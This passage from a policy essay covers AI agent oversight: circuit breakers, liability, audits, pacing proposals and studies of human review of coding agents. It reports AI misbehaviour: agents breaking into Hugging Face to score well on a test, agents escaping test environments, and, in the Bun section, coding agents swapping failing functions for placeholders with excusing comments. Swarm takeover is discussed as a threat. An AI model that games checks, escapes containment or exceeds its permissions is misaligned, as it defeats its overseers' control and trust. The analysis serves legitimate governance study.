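Johnson and Verdicchio reach a similar conclusion by looking at how machines are designed. They use the term "sociotechnical blindness" for overlooking the people who fund, build, deploy and monitor an AI system. They criticize a thought experiment by the researcher Steve Omohundro, in which a chess robot kills the person trying to unplug it because it can't win games when it is off. They ask who gave a chess robot an arm that could hold a knife, and software to move it. A Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, may take an unpredictable path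 across the carpet, but it won't fly, because its design limits what it can do.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias imagined a robot dog that learns to gallop to save its battery and runs into a child. He argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible. Johnson and Verdicchio answer that designers who designed the dog to save its battery should also have designed it to avoid obstacles.

The argument about responsibility holds even if a machine does harm without wanting anything. Nobody can shift the blame to an agent that has no purposes, and the people who released it have to answer for it. Mueller's advice to look for the humans behind the machine still applies after the Hugging Face attack.

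Doubting that machines can have motives of their own offers little reassurance about controlling them. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* shares Mueller's doubts but still warns that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. Mueller grants that stored human intelligence can get out of control in a way that makes it seem autonomous. His claim that only a living thing could work against its program also depends on what "program" means. OpenAI's agents broke people's instructions by following a policy that training had produced, and they didn't have to be alive for the instructions and the policy to conflict.

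A Roomba is also much more limited than a present-day agent. In 2017, Johnson and Verdicchio pointed out that a Microsoft chatbot that had picked up racial slurs from Twitter had not learned to use internet banking. But an agent with a web browser and the ability to write and run code needs no new hardware to do that. It can do whatever the computer and its permissions allow, so the limits have to come from the permissions.

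### What circuit breakers do

In stock markets, programs without purposes of their own did harm, and an institution responded. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* lists automated trading among the technologies that people learned to manage through ordinary standards and procedures.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell to about 9 per cent below the previous day's close, with most of the drop taking only minutes, and then recovered most of the loss almost as fast. Some shares briefly changed hands for a penny. US regulators traced part of the trouble to a fund's program for selling some $4.1 billion of futures, contracts whose value follows the share index. It sold at a rate of

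*sales per minute* = 0.09 × *trading volume in the previous minute*,

regardless of price. When high-speed traders began passing the contracts back and forth, volume rose, so the program sold faster into a falling market. Others have disputed how much this one program mattered. But it did exactly what its owner had told it to do, as in Wiener's bottle factory.

A five-second pause in trading stopped the fall in futures. The exchange's software triggered the pause automatically when it detected that the next trades would push the price too far. Buyers came back, and the price began to recover.

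American markets now have two main kinds of circuit breaker. One covers the whole market and depends on how far the S&P 500 index falls from the previous day's close. A fall of 7 per cent stops all share trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13 per cent stops it for another 15, though neither halt applies in the last 35 minutes of the day. A fall of 20 per cent closes the market until the next day.

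The other covers single shares. For most large companies, nobody may trade more than 5 per cent above or below the average price of the previous five minutes. If the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes.

Normally people have to notice a problem, understand it and decide what to do before they can stop it. With a circuit breaker, a computer detects the fall and halts trading at once, so people can work out what happened and decide what to do while prices stand still. In 15 minutes, a fund manager can find out whether the bad news is true and switch off a faulty program. The drawback is that investors may lose 7 per cent before the first halt. In March 2020, when the pandemic reached the markets, the 7 per cent breaker halted trading on four days, and the fall did not reach 13 per cent on any of them.

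Circuit breakers are easier to use in markets than with AI agents because trouble can be detected from a single number, every trade has to go through venues that obey the same rule, and a needless halt does little harm. A company can build similar breakers for agents, with triggers such as money spent, files deleted or a connection to an unknown address. But there is no signal comparable to a 7 per cent market fall when an agent misleads a supplier, and an agent that finds another way out of its test environment is beyond the breakers' control. Even in finance, market breakers didn't prevent faulty software from nearly ruining the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012.

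A badly designed circuit breaker can also do harm. In January 2016, China introduced one that paused trading at a 5 per cent fall and closed the market at 7 per cent. The two triggers were so close that investors probably hurried to sell before the second. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator dropped the rule.

### The institutions on offer for AI

The simplest institution is liability, which makes a company pay for the harm its agents do. Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars, where Waymo had the best safety record and the most commercial success, while Uber sold its self-driving unit and Cruise lost its licence. They think safety contributed to success. But four companies, including Tesla, are not much evidence. A regulator's power to revoke licences also contributed to these outcomes, and American developers need no licence to train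 an AI model.

Liability works less well when the cause of a harm is hard to prove, as with social media, and when the harm exceeds what the company owns. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a one-in-1,000 risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can lose at most $100 billion, so its expected loss is only $100 million. A $500 million safeguard that removed the risk would cost less than the expected damage but more than the company's expected loss, so the company would have a financial reason not to buy it.

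Incident reporting helps people learn from failures that never reach a court. Narayanan and Kapoor criticize the AI Incident Database for depending on news reports, which limits it to incidents that journalists found. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a wave of state laws that require companies to report critical incidents. California's SB 53 generally gives large developers 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. That is fast enough to warn other companies, but too slow to stop an attack that lasts only a weekend.

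Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits. Audits suit the kind of failure Narayanan and Kapoor describe, in which a company didn't use available, known safeguards, because an auditor can check whether they are switched on. But if the length of task that agents can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between audits. An auditor's approval of a company's controls in January is therefore weak evidence that they will contain the models the company is testing in December.

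The federal government chose a lighter approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promises four layers of control:

- internal controls on its models, including controls to ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", in the wording The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces;
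- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

The Accord's four-layer structure is sensible and similar to the one banks use. But it is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, so courts cannot enforce it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it has no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could both pass after very different tests. The reports go to the board, and none of the four layers requires a company to publish them. Unlike a circuit breaker, the Accord also sets no result at which a company must stop.

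The signatories promise to meet regularly and set standards, and they say it may make sense to turn the four steps into law over time. Crowell & Moring notes that Congress is already considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of the same principles. The firm also warns that the meetings could raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development.

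### Time to learn

These institutions all improve by learning from failures, and with earlier technologies they had decades to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that transport has had over a century to develop safety standards, and that manufacturers weren't considered responsible for safety in the first decades of the car. They also recognize that law tends to lag behind technology (the "pacing problem"), but argue that slow adoption will give regulators time to respond. They agree that regulators might act too late if adoption in consequential work turned out to be fast, and they want people to keep measuring how fast it is.

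The history of circuit breakers gives some support to both sides. The United States first adopted them in 1988, after the October 1987 crash. In 2010 the market-wide version was still badly set, because after 2.30 pm even a 10 per cent fall would not have halted trading. The present triggers date from 2013, so the rule took 25 years to reach its current form. But regulators approved the first breakers for single shares only five weeks after the crash of May 2010. They could act quickly because they already had authority over the exchanges, a record of every trade, and staff who could read it.

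The delay after a failure depends less on the age of the technology than on what is already in place. Some of what is needed now exists for AI. OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face attack in August, a month after the event. But no American regulator had the kind of record the exchanges had, or a rule it could tighten by September. An investigation as thorough as those that follow plane crashes might take 18 months. At the present rate of progress, agents would by then complete tasks more than 20 times as long as the ones being investigated.

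Christiano thinks even fast institutions may not have enough time. He expects AI to begin automating AI research within a year or two, and thinks a swarm of agents could overthrow a government as early as 2027. Narayanan and Kapoor would consider these forecasts far too early. But their own plan includes research into better methods of control, tools that put those methods into practice, and changes in how companies work. In the follow-up essay, they call standards for how companies govern themselves a key way to "pace the frontier", a phrase borrowed from people who want to slow AI development.

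## The view that people must limit the pace and degree of autonomy

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on slow adoption to give institutions time to learn. Others doubt that institutions will get this time unless people restrict the technology. Some of them would limit how much a system may do without human involvement, and others would limit how fast companies build more capable systems.

### Why hold back the technology?

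The American sociologist William Ogburn described the underlying problem in *Social Change* (1922) and called it cultural lag. Parts of a society that depend on one another change at different speeds, and machines usually change first. In one of his examples, industrial accidents, American factories filled with dangerous machinery in the decades after 1870, while courts kept applying rules from the age of small workshops, under which an injured worker usually had to prove that his employer was at fault. Most states introduced compensation without proof of fault only in the 1910s, so injured workers and their families bore the cost of the lag for about 40 years.

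The pacing problem, which Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, is a cultural lag between a technology and the law. Suppose the length of task that AI agents can complete doubles every *d* months, and a rule takes *L* months to get from first draft to enforcement. By then agents complete tasks

2^(*L*/*d*)

times as long as when the drafting began. With *L* at 18 and *d* at 4, that is about 23 times. If the legislature works twice as fast, the factor falls to just under 5. But it falls by exactly as much if the technology develops half as fast, because only the ratio matters. The pacing problem alone therefore doesn't settle which of the two people should change.

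The case for slowing the technology depends on why a legislature takes 18 months to make a rule. Some of the delay is habit, which the legislature can reduce by meeting more often. The rest of the time is spent learning what the technology does, hearing from the people the rule would bind, and correcting the draft. Skipping those steps would produce a rule sooner, but probably a worse one.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, added a second reason in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can easily change a technology but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was lead in petrol, which became hard to remove once manufacturers had designed engines and refineries around it. Even a parliament that could legislate overnight wouldn't know early on what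 to prohibit. Slowing the spread of a technology gives people more time to see its effects while few depend on it.

Slowing adoption works only if people use and study the technology in the meantime. Collingridge also put more weight on keeping decisions easy to reverse than on speed. By that standard, an office that adopts email agents within a month but keeps staff who can answer the mail has made a safer choice than one that takes three years to adopt them and dismisses all those staff.

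In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, compared political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a walking tree who takes a whole day to say hello, and wanted them to move faster. By September 2026, he also wanted AI companies to slow down.

### Limits on autonomy

Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, base their limit on three levels of autonomy. A system at level 1 achieves objectives that people set. For example, an email agent asks suppliers for a discount when its manager tells it to. A system at level 2 also adapts to changes in its environment, so the agent tries telephoning when suppliers stop answering emails. A system at level 3 develops its own objectives, so the agent decides by itself that the office should have different suppliers.

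They call AI fully autonomous if it is at level 3 and lacks "responsible human oversight", and argue that people must never allow such AI. They don't object to autonomy as such, but they oppose setting an end date for the limit because some of their reasons for it will continue to apply. For example, systems that learn from human data can pick up prejudice and deceit, which no generation of humans has got rid of.

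In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face opposed building agents that write and run new code without fixed constraints. They ranked systems by how much control the user gives up, with these agents at the highest level and programs in which a model only processes text at the lowest.

A rule about whether agents may run code they have written would be much easier to enforce than a rule about their objectives. An inspector can check whether an agent has that permission, but a strict rule would affect many ordinary coding agents, including those that now write most of Anthropic's software. A rule about objectives would interfere less with current products, but it is hard to apply. For example, people gave the agents that attacked Hugging Face the objective of scoring well on a test, and the agents came up with the break-in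 as a means. A lawyer for the developer could argue that the agents were at level 1 and had merely chosen a terrible method.

Adewumi and colleagues also concede that a weapon at level 2, without responsible oversight, is enough to threaten humanity's existence. This suggests that oversight matters more to their argument than the level does. But a company could satisfy the rule by appointing an overseer, and would need some way to show that she does more than sign off. Limiting what a system can do avoids some of this problem. A company can deny an agent the means to fire a weapon or delete the only copy of a database, whatever the agent's objectives are.

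### Limits on pace

The idea of slowing AI development as a whole became prominent in March 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Later that year, Alaga and Schuett proposed more selective pauses in *Coordinated pausing*. If a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause certain work and other developers would pause related work until they had adequate precautions. The length of a pause would then depend on a safety condition rather than an arbitrary period such as six months.

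On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included senior executives. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development (text reproduced by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They argued that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the means to slow down together don't exist. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. OpenAI endorsed the statement as a company, which was easier because the statement committed nobody to a date, a threshold or a method of checking.

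In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the time had come to limit the pace of AI development. AI had begun to speed up that development, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents would do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet by infecting computers and controlling them remotely.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. Each leading company would first admit *embedded evaluators*, outside experts with much the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where competition law hinders this. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that compliance can be verified.

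The evaluators are meant to make the other steps credible. They would monitor training as well as test finished models, check whether a company follows its stated practices, and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. A company can prepare for an inspector who visits once a year, but it is harder to mislead someone who attends its meetings.

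Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have used the time well. Studying the dangers of agents with that year's models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and attack computers, so researchers now have something to study. He believes an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would also spend the time on testing, more careful operations, and learning to see what happens inside models.

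This could go wrong if the most dangerous behaviour appears only in more capable models. Researchers who spend two years on today's models might then still be experimenting on something like bacteria, to use his own comparison. Nobody can tell in advance whether this will happen, but at least some of the known problems, such as agents leaving their test environments, occur in models that researchers already have.

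### A speed limit on self-improvement

On 30 November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposing five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a link between progress in capabilities and progress in safety. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) explains that the risk assessments would cover training and internal use as well as commercial release. Existing rules that begin at release would not cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which began during testing.

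The newest idea, the speed limit, would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days after finishing a substantially more powerful model before using it to help build later ones. A government agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from getting out of control.

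The comparison is apt, as a simple model shows. If each generation of AI takes *b* days to build, and *w* days must pass before it can help with the next, the number of generations in a year is at most

365 / (*b* + *w*).

With *b* at 120 days, a company can produce about three generations a year without a wait and 1.7 with a 90-day wait. If automation cuts *b* to 10 days, the company could produce more than 36 generations a year without a wait, but still fewer than four with the 90-day wait. The wait therefore reduces the number of generations by about 43% in the slow case and 90% in the fast case. A 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted for itself, is much weaker and would allow about 15 generations a year in the fast case.

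These invented figures overstate the effect, because a company could keep working with its previous model during the wait. It could also make each new model a larger improvement, or train one model continuously so that nobody could say when a new one was finished. A regulator would therefore have to define "substantially more powerful" in a way that companies can't easily avoid.

The fifth principle has the same difficulty. According to UA.News, the law could either limit the computing power that companies use to make models more capable or forbid them to train or deploy models above a certain capability without matching safeguards. Amodei prefers the second option and would let a regulator choose the thresholds. Computing power is easier to measure, but companies also find ways to get more capability out of the same computers.

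A few hours later, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if it were far enough beyond human understanding, which is close to Wiener's worry. The limits would rise as safety techniques and people's own abilities improved. Before crossing each threshold, a company would have to show adequate safeguards, starting with evidence that people can still monitor what the model does.

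To set the thresholds, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the *i*-th piece of text that actually came next, then over *N* pieces

*perplexity* = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*).

A model that gives the right piece of text one chance in ten every time has a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. Suppose two companies' models give the same passage the same overall probability, 1 in 10^200, but one company divides the passage into 200 pieces and the other into 250. The first company reports a perplexity of 10 and the second 6.3, although their models predict the passage equally well. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according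 to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

Diario TI notes that OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would verify it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. OpenAI relies on agreement between companies, while Amodei wants public agencies or licensed testers to have the power to block a model.

### What the companies have paused

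In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety rules it sets for itself, and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the attack on Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had suspended for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that it also delayed its largest planned run of such training until 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests of its models and suspended some riskier training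 for several weeks.

In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after another agent got around its restrictions. It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Anthropic's next delay was more deliberate, moving the start of pretraining for its next leading model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if safety and security hadn't improved enough by January. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees are following. Smaller-scale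 research continues. The 14-day wait is also in force, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that it could grow over time.

These pauses show that companies can stop costly work despite competition, at least briefly, but they don't mean that the industry has slowed. If METR's measure of task length doubles every four months, a rival that keeps working during a six-week delay improves on that measure by about 27 per cent. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

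The effect of a pause also depends on what a company pauses. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who endorsed Amodei's September essay, thought research was unlikely to slow down but companies could keep new capabilities from the public. That would reduce misuse by customers, but it would not have stopped the July attack, because one of the models involved was an unreleased model that OpenAI was still testing.

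### The case against slowing down

Trump's main objection to strict rules is that they could slow American progress and let China catch up, an argument reported in InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* reports that he accepted a need for some regulation while playing down the need for checks.

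Amodei partly agrees with him about China. He rejects an outright pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. According to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026), he proposes combining domestic rules with measures to block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, remote use of data centres from China, and the theft or copying of American models.

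He says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, yet he hopes to gain an extra year or two. A one-year lead can't provide two extra years unless the controls hold China back by roughly another year or China slows down too. The Chinese newspaper Global Times has already denounced his plan as a way to hold back China's AI. But if Chinese companies progress largely by copying American models, they will slow down when the Americans do. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi thinks the American lead is larger in this sense, because catching up with the best models is easier than improving on them.

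Competition between companies raises a similar problem, which Axios calls a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies can each slow down or race. If both slow down, each gets 3 points, and if both race, each gets 2. A company that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 1. Racing is better by one point whatever the other company does, so both race. Both would be better off slowing down, but only an enforceable rule would make them do so.

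But suppose racing while a rival slows down is so dangerous, even for the company that races, that it is worth only 2.5 points. Then a company that trusts its rival to slow down does best by slowing down too. It needs reassurance more than punishment, and embedded evaluators could supply that reassurance. OpenAI's complaint fits this second game. The company says it paused in September at a "real competitive cost" without knowing whether rivals had comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Whether voluntary standards can work therefore depends partly on how dangerous each company believes racing is, and companies may disagree. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has implied that an industry-wide slowdown isn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's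 *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

The objections about China and rival companies apply only when some developers slow down and others don't, so they don't count against a pause that everyone joins and can verify. But even a worldwide pause would delay AI's benefits for everyone. Amodei knows the harm a delay can do because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

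About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a third of those deaths, which is a generous assumption, delaying it by one year would lead to 20 million more deaths. Human extinction would kill 8 billion people, so the delay would save lives overall if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.25 percentage points. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, puts that chance at 10 per cent within a decade. If he is right, the delay would only have to remove a fortieth of the risk to break even. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1 per cent should reject the delay even if it removed the risk entirely. This calculation leaves out future generations and lesser disasters, and it treats every benefit as delayed, although doctors could go on using existing models. But it shows why people who agree on the value of AI can disagree sharply about slowing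 it down.

Other critics fear that limits would entrench the leading companies. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objected that rules aimed only at companies with large legal teams let those companies write the rules and shut out newcomers. According to Freedom Bunker, he also complained that Amodei says nothing about how to restrain the regulators themselves. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to capture its regulators. In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted leaked, which gave critics more to object to. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that the bill applied only to harms of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion, and in effect let only the Commerce Department stop a model.

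The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of sight, whereas people are arguing about AI rules in public. Under Amodei's November proposal, states could also pass stricter rules and companies that complied could still be liable for harm, provisions that a company seeking protection would probably leave out. This objection applies to agreements and laws, not to a company that pauses alone, which gives its competitors an advantage.

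Verification is also a problem only for a shared slowdown, since anyone can pause alone without checking on others. Thezvi reports that AI companies have let evaluators in but haven't given them an employee's full access, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that risk reports would restrain a company determined to game them. If evaluators can't see everything inside an American company that invited them, verifying a Chinese laboratory's compliance will be much harder.

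Some people think Amodei asks for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant developer joined it. That is a fair question, because Amodei's other reasons for rejecting a pause don't depend on China. They are AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely, a belief Thezvi says the essay doesn't explain.

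Congress has not yet acted on any of this. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) describes a "chilly reception" for the November proposals outside Anthropic. In *AI*, Parekh (2026) notes that Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto.

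## Can people check work done at machine speed?

The need to slow AI down depends partly on whether people can check its work as fast as it arrives. Software development is the best place to look for evidence, because coding agents leave a record of what they proposed and how people responded.

### What people approve

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default for most individual and team customers so that an automated checker reviews commands instead. The checker blocks commands that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

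Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97 per cent of permission prompts. That proves little by itself, since a perfectly careful reviewer would do the same if only 3 per cent of the commands were bad. But a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips the prompts, so many users weren't reviewing at all. Users did reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposed, which suggests that they pay attention when a question seems worth it.

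To measure how carefully people review permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The automated checker blocked 937 (89 per cent) of the same commands.

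The testers also got worse as they went on. They refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat. The drop is a measurement of the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues had predicted.

Anthropic also reports that the checker blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and that people refused 6 that the checker allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

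| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding a person to the checker would therefore have caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the checker let through. If people's mistakes were unrelated to the checker's, the testers should have refused about 16. They may have refused fewer because the commands that the checker missed looked harmless to people too. Six is a small number, but the result is a reason not to assume that two reviewers make unrelated mistakes.

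One dangerous command can be enough to wipe a database, so a reviewer may have to stop all of them. If she catches each with probability *c*, and her catches are independent, she stops all *k* with probability

*c*^*k*.

With *c* at 0.136, she stops three out of three about once in 400 attempts. The checker would stop three out of three about 70 per cent of the time, but ten out of ten only 31 per cent of the time.

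The independence assumption matters a lot. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study can't show whether someone who caught one would catch the next. If 13.6 per cent of reviewers are always vigilant and the rest never are, the chance of stopping all three commands stays at 13.6 per cent. Under independence, a reviewer has a 35 per cent chance of catching at least one of the three, and catching one may make her suspicious enough to end the session.

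There are reasons to discount the study. Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when customers leave its agents running longer. The testers weren't risking their own projects, so they may have been less careful than a developer working on her company's live system. Anthropic doesn't report how often the checker blocked harmless commands in the study, and a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the checker. But users chose their own mode, so this compares different people doing different work, and another AI model graded the sessions.

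Even so, the gap between the testers and the checker is hard to explain away. If developers with something to lose caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still catch only 41 per cent. An agent working under the checker could propose almost eight times as many dangerous commands before the same number got through as under the testers. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That may be sensible if such requests are rare enough for people to review them the way they review plans, but the experiment didn't test this.

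### When output outgrows its reviewers

Approving a command takes seconds, but reviewing finished code can take hours. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose chief technology officer decided in June 2025 to use AI to double output, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before someone merges it into the main code.

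The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. The company was also growing, so total pull requests rose 3.1-fold. The number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, which doubled the load on each reviewer.

The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Human reviewers left a written comment on 39 per cent of pull requests at first and on 21 per cent at the end. They approved about half without comment throughout.

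The totals suggest that people kept reviewing code even as the percentage of pull requests they commented on fell. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026. People commented on roughly 39 of the first 100 and 65 of the later 310. The number that got no human review grew ninefold, from roughly 11 to 99.

He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, although they note that it slipped from 91 to 85 per cent. The merge rate is a poor measure of code quality in any case, because it shows how often reviewers approve changes, and they may approve more readily when they are overloaded or when an AI tool has already approved the change.

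Reverts, in which someone undoes a merged change, are more informative. Their share of all pull requests fell slightly, when it should have risen if overloaded reviewers had let through a lot of obviously broken code. But a developer reverts a change only after somebody notices the fault. The OpenBSD flaw would have counted as good code by both measures for the 27 years before AI models found it. He and his colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but that they can't rule out slower problems, such as code becoming harder to maintain. These measures can't support a much stronger conclusion.

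Their company was also unusually keen on AI, and studies of public projects give a more mixed picture. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61 per cent of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects, though some maintainers may have read them without leaving a comment. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the typical project merges almost nothing without review.

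Both can be right, because the first study pools all pull requests and the second compares projects. If nine projects each review all ten of their agents' changes and a tenth accepts 910 without review, then 91 per cent of changes go unreviewed, although the typical project reviews everything. In projects that skipped reviews, people left 69 per cent of agents' changes to tests unreviewed, but only 25 per cent of their bug fixes. They seem to give riskier changes more attention.

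The number of review comments doesn't show how good the reviews are. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that the work of four of the five agents it studied drew more comments than human work did. But in the reviews examined by *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, agents had written 72 per cent of the comments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, found that human comments per thousand lines had fallen for both AI-assisted code and other code. This suggests that reviewers under pressure also read their colleagues' work less closely.

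### A million lines in eleven days

Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. In May 2026, he used an unreleased Anthropic model to translate Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so his account, *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), isn't neutral, but it describes in unusual detail how he checked the work.

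The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, so the agents translated about 48,700 lines a day for 11 days. Sumner, the only engineer, merged a change that added 1,009,272 lines. To read them all in 11 eight-hour days, he would have had to read about 11,500 lines an hour, or more than three a second. At an assumed rate of 400 lines an hour, one reviewer would need about 2,500 hours, or 63 working weeks, and finishing in 11 days would take 29 reviewers.

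Sumner read some of the code, comparing the old and new versions side by side, but he relied mostly on tests. Bun already had a suite of about 60,000 tests that make more than a million checks. The tests are written in a third language, so he could run them on both versions. When the full suite first ran, 972 test files failed, and two days later only 23 did. He merged the new version after every test had passed on all six types of computer that Bun supports and he had made sure that the tests had really run.

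Two further AI agents reviewed each change before it went in. They saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume the change was wrong. When they kept missing something, Sumner changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. When he told the coding agents to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders and wrote long comments to excuse these workarounds. He added a rule that reviewers should reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem went away within hours.

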